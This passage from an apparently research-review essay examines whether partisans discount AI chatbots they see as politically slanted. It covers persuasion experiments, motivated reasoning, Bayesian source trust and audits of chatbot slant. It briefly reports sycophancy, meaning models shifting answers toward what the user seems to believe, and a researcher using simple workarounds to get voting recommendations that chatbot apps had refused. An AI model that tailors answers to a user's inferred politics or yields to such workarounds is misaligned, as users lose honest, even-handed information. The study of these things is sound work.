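Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether a cue from a party leader makes partisans less receptive to an opposing argument. They used 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues, and showed some partisans that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leaders' positions changed partisans' attitudes, often by more than the messages did, but the messages were just as persuasive to people who knew their leader disagreed. Rand, in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, describes partisans as treating the cue and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence.

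The result held across issues, demographic groups and types of cue. Brailey and Kelly (2024) repeated the analysis in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found no problems, although a reproduction of this kind doesn't show whether a new sample would respond similarly. The original experiment gave participants only the leaders' positions. In ordinary life, partisan media would also supply reasons for those positions, and those reasons might weaken an opposing argument more than the positions alone.

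Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, tested whether distrust of fact-checkers weakens the effect of their warnings. They first validated a measure of trust in fact-checkers with 1,000 people, then pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants in total. Each participant judged true and false news posts, either without labels or with warnings on most of the false ones. On average, the labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%. Among the people who distrusted fact-checkers most, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

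These effects were 53% smaller than average for belief and 32% smaller for sharing. These people discounted the labels heavily, but on average they still moved toward the fact-checkers' view. Trust could not be randomly assigned, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

The Psychologist reports two explanations that Martel and Rand proposed. People may believe a particular warning while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general, and they may worry about their reputation if they share something that carries a warning. The second explanation could account for why distrust weakened the warnings' effect on sharing less than their effect on belief. *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024), a press release about the study, raises the further possibility that politically engaged Republicans express distrust because party cues have taught them to, rather than because they feel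 it deeply. If the same is true of chatbots, people who call one biased in a survey might still believe much of what it tells them.

### How both sets of results can hold

The students in Cohen's study followed their party against their own preferences, while partisans in the Tappin experiment still responded to arguments against their leader's position. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a party cue can change people's views a lot without changing how they respond to an argument. Suppose, in an example with invented numbers, that a Republican leader opposes a new tax and researchers measure Republicans' average support for it on a scale of 0 to 100.

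| | No leader cue | Republican leader opposes the tax |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | 40 | 30 |
| Argument for the tax | 46 | 36 |

The argument adds 6 points with or without the cue, and the cue removes 10 points with or without the argument. Anyone who compared only the 40 (neither argument nor cue) with the 36 (both) would mistake this for backfire.

Cohen's second experiment is ambiguous about whether party cues reduced the influence of policy content. The generous policy led by 1.44 points without cues and trailed by 1.80 with them. Students could have produced that reversal by ignoring the policy's content, or by giving the content its full weight and the party cues a weight of 3.24 points. The first experiment is better evidence that the cues reduced the influence of content, because it paired both policies with both parties. Averaged over the two cues, liberals in that experiment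 preferred the generous policy by only about 0.4 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.6.

Content probably counted for less in Cohen's experiment than arguments did in Tappin and colleagues' partly because the content was ambiguous. A student who doesn't know what welfare normally pays can't easily judge $250 or $800 a month, and may rely on the party to decide whether a sum is decent or wasteful. An argument includes an interpretation of the facts. This explanation fits Bullock's finding that content matters more when people know something about the policy.

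The experiments by Druckman and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the later results, since Trump and Biden led sharply polarized parties. But Druckman and colleagues compared strong arguments with weak ones on two issues, whereas Tappin and colleagues measured whether arguments on 24 issues moved people at all. Polarization might make partisans worse at telling good arguments from bad ones without making them less open to argument in general. No experiment described here tests this possibility directly.

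For chatbots, a more important difference is whether the cue casts doubt on the source. Trump's opposition to a policy gives a Republican no reason to think that whoever wrote an argument for it got the facts wrong. If he thinks a chatbot is liberal, his doubts are about the facts it presents. The distrust studies are therefore closer to the chatbot case than the leader-cue study is, and they do find discounting.

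Partisan speakers can also be less persuasive than neutral ones. *Endorsements vs. information* reports US experiments on COVID-19 messages in which partisan endorsers often lowered people's intention to get vaccinated and Trump's endorsement polarized responses. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often had positive effects on average and seldom polarized responses.

Partisans' expectations of what a speaker will say also matter. In Cohen's first experiment, both groups liked the generous policy better than the harsh one when Republicans supported it (4.94 against 3.70), and tended to prefer the harsh policy when Democrats did. To separate the influence of the message from that of the speaker, *Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023) compared pro-immigrant and anti-immigrant speeches by both Barack Obama and Donald Trump with an actor's recordings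 of the same words. An earlier version of the paper, *Can Leaders Persuade?*, reports that leaders persuaded when listeners heard an unexpected message from a source they considered reliable.

*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) reports a field trial that spent $100,000 showing YouTube users a 27-second video of Trump's favourable comments about COVID-19 vaccines. The estimated effect was 103 additional vaccinations per county across 1,014 counties, but the evidence is weak (one-tailed p = 0.097). If messages that are unexpected from their source do carry extra weight, a chatbot that people think is liberal could be unusually persuasive when its answer favours Republicans.

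### Predictions for an AI seen as out-party

In the tax example, a neutral source would move the Republican's belief in the chatbot's claim from 30 to 40. The accounts above predict different results if he thinks the chatbot is liberal.

| Account | Predicted movement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Party over policy | Near 0, or negative | Strongest if he doesn't know the issue and takes the answer as his opponents' position |
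| Source credibility | About +3 at first | The discount fades unless something reminds him of the source |
| Shared interests | From 0 to +10 | Depends on whether he thinks the chatbot's makers want to mislead him, and whether he can check |
| Separate evidence | +10 from the argument | The label may have a separate effect of its own |
| Distrusted fact-checkers | About +5 | Applies to brief factual verdicts |

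The second and fifth rows use the 71% and 53% attenuations from the experiments. These figures are better read as a rough range than as forecasts, because neither experiment involved a chatbot and *Pravda* in 1951 is an extreme comparison. On tax cuts, the first row is probably the least likely, because the Republican already knows his party's position and the chatbot's answer doesn't change it.

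The three-group experiment in the first section can't distinguish between these accounts. It needs a fourth group, whose members learn only that a chatbot with a Democratic lean disputes their view, without seeing its reasons. Suppose their average belief in the chatbot's claim falls from 30 to 24, while the group that sees both the notice and the full answer averages 34. The answer has then added its full 10 points, so the apparent discount of 60% comes entirely from the notice, and a stronger argument would help as much with these Republicans as with anyone else. If the notice alone leaves their belief at 30 and the full answer still raises it only to 34, they are discounting the argument itself.

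## Motivated rejection or reasonable distrust

If the four-group experiment shows that Republicans discount the chatbot's argument itself, they might do so because accepting the answer would embarrass their party, or because they honestly doubt the chatbot's facts. *Motivated rejection* means resisting a claim to protect one's party or an earlier opinion, rather than because the evidence is weak. A record of accurate answers might persuade users who distrust the chatbot's facts, but it would do little to persuade those who are protecting their party.

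The argument that loyalty drives the discount has three steps:

1. Partisans give a claim less weight when it comes from the other side.
2. They give it less weight than the source's reliability warrants.
3. Only loyalty can explain the excess.

Most experiments establish only that partisans discount claims. Martel and Rand, for example, measured how heavily people who distrust fact-checkers discount warning labels, but not how heavily they should. Calling a discount excessive requires a standard for how much weight the source deserves. Even an excessive discount may not come from partisan loyalty. A Republican whose friends told him that a chatbot invents statistics may discount its claims far too heavily even if he doesn't care which answer it gives.

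### How much a reasonable person would discount

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, provides a standard. A source's claim counts as evidence to the extent that the source would be more likely to make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose the Republican gives the claim that tax cuts don't pay for themselves a 30% chance of being true. After a source makes the claim, his belief should be:

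belief after = (0.30 × T) ÷ (0.30 × T + 0.70 × F)

T is the chance that the source would make the claim if the claim were true, and F is the chance that it would make the claim if the claim were false. For a neutral source with a T of 80% and an F of 20%, the result is 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 63%. These invented numbers make the neutral source more persuasive than in the earlier tax example, so the differences are easier to see.

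| How he sees the source | Makes the claim if true | Makes the claim if false | Belief after | Attenuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 63% | 0% |
| Favours the claim | 90% | 60% | 39% | 72% |
| Makes the claim regardless | 90% | 90% | 30% | 100% |
| Perverse | 40% | 60% | 22% | 123% |

The source that favours the claim persuades the user less because it would often make the claim even if it were false. An attenuation of 72% is about what Hovland and Weiss found between trusted and distrusted sources, yet the calculation does not include party loyalty. A user can therefore discount a claim heavily while reasoning flawlessly from his own view of the source.

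It can also be reasonable to believe the claim less after hearing it. If the Republican thinks the source is more likely to make the claim when it is false, his belief should fall, for example from 30% to 22%. An experimenter would record this as backfire. But the Republican would have to think the chatbot is less accurate than a coin toss, which is a much stronger opinion than thinking it is liberal. People might think that of an enemy's propaganda office, but probably few think it of a chatbot they also use for everyday questions.

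The same formula shows why an unexpected answer can persuade. Suppose the chatbot he thinks favours the claim denies it instead. It would do so 10% of the time if the claim were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The neutral source would deny the claim 20% and 80% of the time. In both cases a denial is four times as likely when the claim is false, so his belief should fall to about 10% whichever source he asked. Suspecting a slant gives him no reason to discount an answer that goes against it.

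Honest reasoners can also come to disagree about the source. Suppose the Republican, who thinks the claim is 30% likely to be true, and a Democrat, who thinks it is 70% likely, both believe a chatbot is equally likely to be always right or just guessing. When the chatbot makes the claim, the Republican should lower his estimate that it is always right from 50% to 38%, and the Democrat should raise hers to 58%. A survey would then find that Democrats trust the chatbot more, although both people started with the same view of it and reasoned correctly from the same answer.

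### The case for motivated reasoning

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gave the theory its standard form. People sometimes want an accurate conclusion and sometimes want a particular one. When they want a particular one, they search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and don't notice how selective the search has been. They still need a case that would satisfy a neutral observer, so they accept an unwelcome conclusion when they can't find a good case against it. On this account, a motivated Republican would dismiss a liberal chatbot's claims only when he could find a respectable reason to.

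One of Kunda's studies shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of what people want to believe. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Among men, consumption made no such difference. The men presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine as the women, so the women's doubts seem to have come from what they stood to lose. Political experiments rarely have a comparison group like those men, because people who share a Republican's beliefs about taxes mostly share his party as well.

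Kunda conceded that prior beliefs could explain many of the other findings. For instance, smokers in an early study were less persuaded than nonsmokers by the US Surgeon General's report on smoking, but they may already have thought smoking was less dangerous.

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, studied how people evaluate arguments against their own views. They surveyed University of Michigan students on issues such as the death penalty. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students rated 14 short arguments, one for and one against a position on each of seven issues. They were asked to judge only how well each conclusion followed from its premise. On five of the seven issues, they rated arguments against their own view about half as strong as arguments for it, and spent significantly longer reading them. When they listed their thoughts, they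 mostly attacked the positions they disagreed with. In a second experiment, on the death penalty alone, students with strong feelings raised more objections to an argument they disagreed with than equally opposed students with weaker feelings did, and repeated themselves more.

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) applied this approach to party politics, using arguments from groups such as the National Rifle Association. In two experiments, 262 students at Stony Brook University rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action, after being told to set their feelings aside. Students with strong opinions or a lot of political knowledge rated their own side's arguments higher and spent 25–50% longer on the other side's. The least knowledgeable students showed little or no bias. After reading the balanced set of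 arguments, the most knowledgeable third held views on affirmative action that were on average 27% more extreme.

These two pairs of researchers doubted that their results proved irrationality. Edwards and Smith pointed out that looking for a flaw takes effort, which is worth making only when a flaw is likely. An argument for a conclusion that seems improbable is more likely to contain one, so it makes sense to check it harder, as a scientist checks the equipment after a result that contradicts an established principle. Their model did not explicitly include motivation. They did think that repeating an objection was irrational if the repetition made it feel like several objections, and that this defence of closer checking works only if people formed their prior beliefs sensibly.

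Taber and Lodge accepted that people may reasonably rely on opinions they have thought through and ignore opponents whose evidence they consider dubious. They also argued that someone who distorts every new fact to fit his opinion can no longer learn from the world. Their design can't show which description fits their students, because they could measure attitudes and knowledge but not randomly assign them, and because every student read the arguments, leaving no control group.

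### Why the usual designs cannot settle it

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, made a more general objection to two common designs. In *outcome switching*, researchers describe the same study to everyone but change whether its result suits the reader's party. In *party-cue* experiments, such as Cohen's, they keep the information the same but change which party endorses it. If responses differ, researchers often conclude that readers' wish to agree with their party distorted their reasoning.

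That conclusion assumes *excludability*, meaning that the random assignment affects the outcome only through the cause under study. Both designs violate this assumption. Changing the result also changes how plausible the study is to someone who already has an opinion, and changing the endorser changes how reliable the information seems. In the tax example, a notice that a chatbot leans Democratic may make a Republican want to reject its answer, but it also gives him information about T and F. Most experiments that attach a party to an AI system have this problem.

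PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes a study in which left-leaning and right-leaning versions of an inconsistent argument used nearly the same sentences in a different order. Participants rated the version with their own side's conclusion higher. Because the texts were similar, the researchers took this as evidence that bias drove the ratings. But the conclusions differed, and someone who already thinks a conclusion is probably true has a weak reason to expect the argument for it to be sounder.

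Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, questioned the evidence for the common claim that motivated reasoning explains the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. They showed that the same gap can appear whether or not people on either side want a particular answer, but they did not show that partisans reason well.

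### Experiments that vary the motive

To get past this problem, researchers have to vary the motive and keep the information the same. Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, came close to doing this in two experiments on the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare), the US health insurance law. In the first, 1,514 people read either an article arguing that the law was raising or lowering health costs, or an unrelated text. Both Democrats and Republicans moved toward the position of the article they read, even when it went against their party. Stronger evidence moved them further but did not change the size of the partisan bias.

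The second experiment had 4,506 participants. Before reading, some partisans wrote about why they were dissatisfied with their own party, and others about why they preferred it and disliked the other. The second task widened the gap between their feelings toward the two parties by 6 to 7 points on a 0–100 scale, about half the increase in the United States over three decades. Kim also randomized whether the article was civil or contained insults, such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic". The table shows how far attitudes to the law moved toward the article's position, in percentage points.

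| Setting | Article that suited the reader's party | Article that went against it |
|---|---|---|
| Own party criticized, civil article | 4 | 6 |
| Other party attacked, insulting article, or both | 7 | 3 |

Hostility halved the effect of unwelcome articles and strengthened the effect of welcome ones. In the hostile settings, the same information widened the gap between the parties by 5 points on average, although readers of unwelcome articles still moved toward the articles' positions. Kim also simulated how unbiased people would update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The results matched the simulation almost perfectly in the calm setting but differed from it in the hostile ones.

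This is better evidence of motivated rejection than an experiment with party labels can give, because random assignment made the calm and hostile groups alike in knowledge and values. But the insults also tell readers something about the author, and it is reasonable to trust a writer less for calling opponents idiots. The writing task has less of this problem. Republicans who had just written against the Democrats did not move after reading a civil article in favour of the law, whereas those who had criticized their own party moved 6 points. But writing about the other party's faults may have reminded people of times it misled the public. Kim measured these effects only immediately after reading, and on a single issue.

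Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used the order of information to test for motivated reasoning. Someone who follows Bayes' rule reaches the same final belief whichever facts come first. A motivated reader can ignore or forget awkward facts more easily if he knows which side he is on before he sees them. If the order affects his final belief, something other than the facts is probably influencing it.

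In their first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real state ballot propositions that politicians of both parties had supported and opposed. Participants read a short argument for or against each one and saw a selection of its supporters and opponents. Support was about 12 points higher when the supporters came from the participant's own party and the opponents from the other, more than twice the effect of reading a favourable argument instead of an unfavourable one. But putting the endorsements before the argument did not increase their effect. The estimated change was a decrease of 0.8 points, and the margin of error ruled out an increase of even 1 point.

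The second study gave another 1,500 participants no party information. Each had to write an argument for or against a proposition and earned a bonus if it was more persuasive than someone else's. Those who learned their side only after reading four pieces of information ended up about 7 points more favourable to the proposition if they had to argue for it than if they had to argue against it. The difference was nearly 5 points larger among those who learned their side first. Having to argue a side distorted how people took in the facts, even when they had no party to defend.

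These results suggest that deciding to argue with a chatbot may distort a user's reasoning more than perceiving it as partisan does. A Republican who asks a quick question about taxes is in a situation like that of the first study, while one who sets out to beat the chatbot in a debate is closer to the second. *The Fairest Test*, a newsletter by a researcher trained in Lodge's tradition, similarly concludes from experiments with arguments tailored to each participant that people resist when arguments viciously attack what they care about. A later section looks at transcripts of users arguing back.

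The ballot study is a weaker test of loyalty on divisive issues. Little and Nunnari needed propositions without a clear party side so that they could vary the endorsements honestly, so participants had little to defend. The order test would also miss loyalty that had shaped people's views before the study. If a Republican came to distrust chatbots years ago because distrust suited his party, he would now discount their answers just as an honest sceptic would. Little and Nunnari consider that kind of motivated reasoning nearly impossible to detect with any design.

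### What would tell the two apart

Time spent on counterarguments is weak evidence of motivated rejection, since an honest sceptic also has reason to check an improbable claim. How people use that time is more informative. Someone trying to find out whether the chatbot is wrong should sometimes conclude that it is right, and should not grow more confident by repeating one objection. In the party-cue results described earlier from *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026), policy information made a difference, but harder thinking had no measurable effect. This fits better with the idea that people use party cues to fill gaps in their knowledge than with the idea that they reason to defend their party.

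Paying people for correct answers should make no difference to an honest sceptic who has already given his best guess. Kim cites experiments in which payment, or having to justify an answer, made people less selective about which information they scrutinized. Payment also reduces *expressive responding*, in which people give their party's answer in a survey without believing it. The timing of the offer could separate these effects. Kunda reviewed studies in which having to justify a judgement reduced bias only if people knew about it before they saw the information. A similar experiment could offer some Republicans money before they read the chatbot's answer and others afterwards. If the later offer worked just as well, party loyalty was probably affecting what they reported more than how they read the chatbot's answer. The researchers would also have to decide which answer is correct, and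 a Republican who distrusts economists might give an answer he does not believe to get the money.

When people respond to the quality of evidence, they are not rejecting it automatically. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, used a national survey that was under way in Britain when a video emerged in the Partygate scandal over gatherings at the prime minister's office during COVID-19 lockdowns. Even the governing party's supporters rated the government's performance lower afterwards. Onishi argues that clear evidence and clear responsibility leave less room for partisan excuses. But people can respond to quality and still be biased, as Kunda found when heavy caffeine drinkers recognized the strong points of an unwelcome study but rated them lower than other readers did. A sharper test would compare how a user treats the parts of an answer he must take on trust with how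 he treats the parts he can check. Distrust of a chatbot is a reason to doubt a revenue figure it quotes, but not a sum he can do himself. If he discounted both equally, party loyalty would be a more likely cause than distrust.

Little and Nunnari describe the most direct test, an experiment by the economist Michael Thaler using messages that carry no information about whether their source is honest. Suppose a Republican's best guess is that growth recovers 50 cents of each dollar of tax cuts, and he thinks the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower. A source that may or may not be truthful then tells him it is lower. Because he considered both equally likely, the message gives him no reason to trust or distrust the source. If he would still trust "higher" more than "lower", his preference is the only obvious reason. Thaler's participants tended to trust messages that moved their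 beliefs in the direction they wanted, which is some of the clearest evidence for motivated reasoning, though few real messages are so simple.

Researchers can also let people learn how reliable a partisan source is. *Facts Over Partisanship* reports three experiments in which participants repeatedly saw messages from in-party and out-party sources and got feedback on which of them to believe. Its title describes the result as evidence-based updating of trust. A chatbot version could show a Republican 20 answers from a system with a Democratic label, then tell him how many were right. If he distrusted the system in good faith and it proved accurate, he should soon stop discounting its answers.

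A still simpler version would tell participants that the researchers tossed a coin to label each answer "liberal chatbot" or "conservative chatbot" and did not change its wording. The label would then carry no information about the answer's reliability, so a Republican who believed the explanation would have no reason to give the "liberal" version less weight. The researchers would need to ask participants whether they believed it, because anyone who suspected a trick could still be discounting the answer in good faith.

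## Which AI systems people see as partisan

Outside experiments, the partisan labels people give chatbots are not randomly assigned. Some users notice a lean in a chatbot's answers, while others have only heard about the company that makes it. *Measured slant* is the lean a test finds in the answers. *Perceived slant* is the lean readers see in them, ideally without knowing which chatbot wrote them. *Reputation* is what people think of a named chatbot or its maker, whether or not they have used it.

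Elon Musk, whose company xAI developed Grok, promotes it as an alternative to "woke" AI. But in late summer 2025, Americans who read unlabelled answers rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, according to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, a newsletter post by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall. About a year later, researchers pressed a newer Grok model to choose candidates in the 2026 midterm elections. When it made a choice, it nearly always picked the Republican, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok Picked Republicans 92% of Time, OpenAI's GPT Picked Democrats 97%* (2026).

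### Scoring the answers

Researchers often test chatbots' politics with quizzes written for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test and Pew's Political Typology Quiz. Grok scored noticeably further right on the Political Compass Test than it had in an earlier researcher's test, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's social network, cited conservative outlets but scored on the left on both quizzes.

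Quizzes also force a chatbot to agree or disagree with statements such as "the government should regulate corporations more", so it can't reply that there are good arguments on both sides. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) instead tested a small Llama model from Meta with 84 unfinished sentences. The model completed them with balanced summaries, although its scores were not exactly at the centre. A model can therefore look liberal on a quiz and close to neutral in ordinary use.

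Open questions can also make a chatbot look more liberal than a quiz does. The *Washington Post* put political questions to six models in 2026 and counted the answers that contained only left-leaning arguments. The share was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, had chosen the conservative answer to almost every question in the Brookings quizzes, but in the *Post*'s test it gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. The Decoder cautions that a one-sided answer can be correct, because some right-leaning positions conflict with the scientific consensus.

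A chatbot's answers may also depend on who seems to be asking, because chatbots tend to shift toward what the user seems to believe, a habit called *sycophancy*. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that audits pick up this habit. If a model infers that an anonymous questioner is a Democrat, it will give Democratic answers, and the audit will record them as the model's own slant. To test this, the researchers gave six models 30 highly partisan survey questions and had them state which answer the questioner wanted to hear before giving their own.

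### Forced to name a candidate

On 21 October 2026, Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. The prompt told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Convovo used the developer interface, through which companies build AI models into their own products, and let the models search the web. It asked about each race three times. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report, worked through the public data, which give these totals:

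| Response | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Anything else | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

The headline figures of 97% and 92% leave out refusals and answers that chose minor candidates. Across all answers, GPT picked the Democrat 75% of the time and Grok picked the Republican 66% of the time. Local politics made only a modest difference. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

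OpenAI objected that the developer interface doesn't show what people see in ChatGPT, which declines to tell users how to vote. On direct recommendations, the evidence supports OpenAI. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer Convovo's question. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit of 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts, AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Parikh later used simple workarounds to get recommendations from the apps. He also argued that the same lean could affect answers to vaguer questions, such as which issues matter most in an election, but Convovo's test didn't measure that.

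The lean also seems to have different origins in the two models. Parikh reran 30 races with web search turned off and the candidates' names supplied. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 of them, while Grok refused in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. In a full rerun of the 479 races, Grok refused all three times in 441 races and GPT in 43, according to 林. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is built into the model and that Grok's comes from what it searches for. Grok's search results had included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts or pages from X in 41%. But the reruns both turned off search and supplied the names, so they can't show that search alone was responsible. Each request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens (fragments of words) of extra text that Convovo had not written and could not read.

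### What readers see when the names are hidden

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of answers from AI models. They put 30 political questions, on topics such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies, then showed participants pairs of unlabelled answers. This produced 180,126 judgements, or about 18 per person, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

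Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in those of seven. People rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, with a perceived lean four times that of Google's, and those of Musk's xAI second. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. In a rerun later that summer, people rated xAI's Grok the most slanted, and only Google's Gemini did not get a noticeably left-leaning rating.

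A model from the Chinese company Alibaba favoured abolishing the death penalty because executions leave no second chance, and it did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers placed this answer on the left. When instructed to take a neutral stance, a Google model set out strong arguments on both sides and described the country as divided.

That short instruction made the answers seem less slanted, especially to Republicans, and readers trusted the neutral answers more. In the later data, Democrats, Republicans and independents each rated answers they saw as unslanted higher in quality than answers that leaned toward their own party.

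Hall accepts that readers may see a correct answer as slanted, and suspects that a chatbot could seem biased merely by sounding certain. The 30 questions mostly involved conflicts of values, so the results don't show how a Republican would judge a factual answer about tax revenue. Hall also found that AI models often rate slant differently from human readers. The Princeton audit and the companies' own tests use AI models as judges, so they may miss slant that users notice.

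### Neutrality as balanced approval

An answer can have no slant and still satisfy nobody, as a refusal often does. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, therefore define neutrality by how people on each side of an issue receive an answer. They first discard any answer if another one would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The answers that remain form what economists call the *Pareto frontier*. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier that minimizes

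|approval from side 1 − approval from side 2|

The study tested this with 200 questions on 20 disputed issues, adapted from Reddit posts, some calm and some angry. Five models answered each question in their default style. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each. Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and rated one unlabelled answer on each. The table shows average approval, from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

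| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, conservative answer | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal answer | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On average, liberals and conservatives liked Grok's default answers almost equally, but only because liberals liked them less than the other models' default answers, while conservatives liked them about as much. But on abortion and universal basic income, liberals liked Grok's answers more than conservatives did, and on deportation and transgender athletes, conservatives liked them more. Grok's answers reached the frontier on 5% of issues, compared with 85% for the balanced answers.

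If conservatives disliked AI-written text in general, they should have marked down the balanced answers too, but they didn't. This suggests GPT's default answers scored lower because of the answers themselves. However, the participants were paid members of an online panel and may be more comfortable with AI than other Americans.

### Do both sides think the chatbot is against them?

In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed that people on opposing sides can each see the same news coverage as biased against them. In their study, 144 Stanford students watched identical US television news reports about the 1982 massacre of civilians in refugee camps in Beirut. Pro-Arab students reported that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students reported 16% and 57%.

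Partisans may see the same report as biased against their side for two reasons. They may judge it by different standards, so someone who thinks the facts overwhelmingly favor his side will find an even-handed report unfair. Each side may also mainly notice and remember the passages that hurt it.

In the Westwood study, Democrats mostly saw the answers as leaning left, though less so than Republicans did. In Hall's rerun, Democrats saw a left lean in three of five major models. If the hostile media effect carried over fully to chatbots, Democrats would see the same answers as leaning right. Communication researchers call the milder pattern, in which the two sides agree on the direction of a bias but not on its size, a *relative* hostile media effect.

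Stray and colleagues found some evidence of the different standards. Participants rated an answer that argued only for their own side about as fair as one that covered both. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one. On moving police funds to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower for the balanced answer than for the liberal one. One participant objected that school vouchers do not have two sides.

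Hiding the models' names may have kept the effect small. The students in 1985 knew they were watching American network news, whereas nobody in these AI studies knew which company's model had written an answer. A direct test would show everyone the same text, labelled "ChatGPT" for some readers and "Grok" for others. If Republicans placed the text further left when it was labelled "ChatGPT" and Democrats placed it further right when it was labelled "Grok", the names would be causing the hostility.

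### How reputations form

Conservatives mostly complain about what chatbots produce. In early 2024, Gemini generated historically inaccurate images of Nazis and the US Founding Fathers, possibly because Google had overcorrected for racial bias, and conservatives attacked the company as "woke". Critics quoted by Fox News accuse ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude of a liberal slant and of favouring left-leaning news outlets. They include Gemini even though it ranked among the most balanced models in several tests.

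In July 2025, the Trump administration issued an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sought to restrict federal purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". The order's examples of ideological bias include "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", according to Brookings. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the order's principles into their contracts for language models. Brookings found no evidence that the mainstream chatbots it tested, except Grok, had become more conservative under this pressure.

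Musk had openly intervened in Grok. In July 2025, a user asked it to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologized for the answer and promised to fix it. The next day, a new version named low birth rates instead. The episode gave liberals reason to think that Musk could change Grok's answers to suit himself, and conservatives reason to think that he was on their side.

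Democrats direct their criticism more at companies and their executives. Brookings lists Mark Zuckerberg's apology for "too much censorship", the plaque with a gold base that Apple's Tim Cook gave Trump, and Musk's time in power in the federal government. Political donations add to the suspicion. Musk has given more than $445 million to support Republicans in the 2026 midterms, according to a Bloomberg figure cited by Bot Mutiny. In early 2026, the QuitGPT campaign urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, partly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used to donate mainly to Democrats but has supported more Republicans in recent years.

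Political donations by a company's leaders are a poor guide to its chatbot's answers. OpenAI's president gave heavily to Trump's side, but its model picked Democrats in nearly every race where it made a choice. Republican complaints about a chatbot's answers and Democratic complaints about its owners can therefore both be accurate. Either kind of complaint can reduce a chatbot's influence if people believe it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), described in a later section, found that warnings of partisan bias made a chatbot less persuasive.

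### Polls by party

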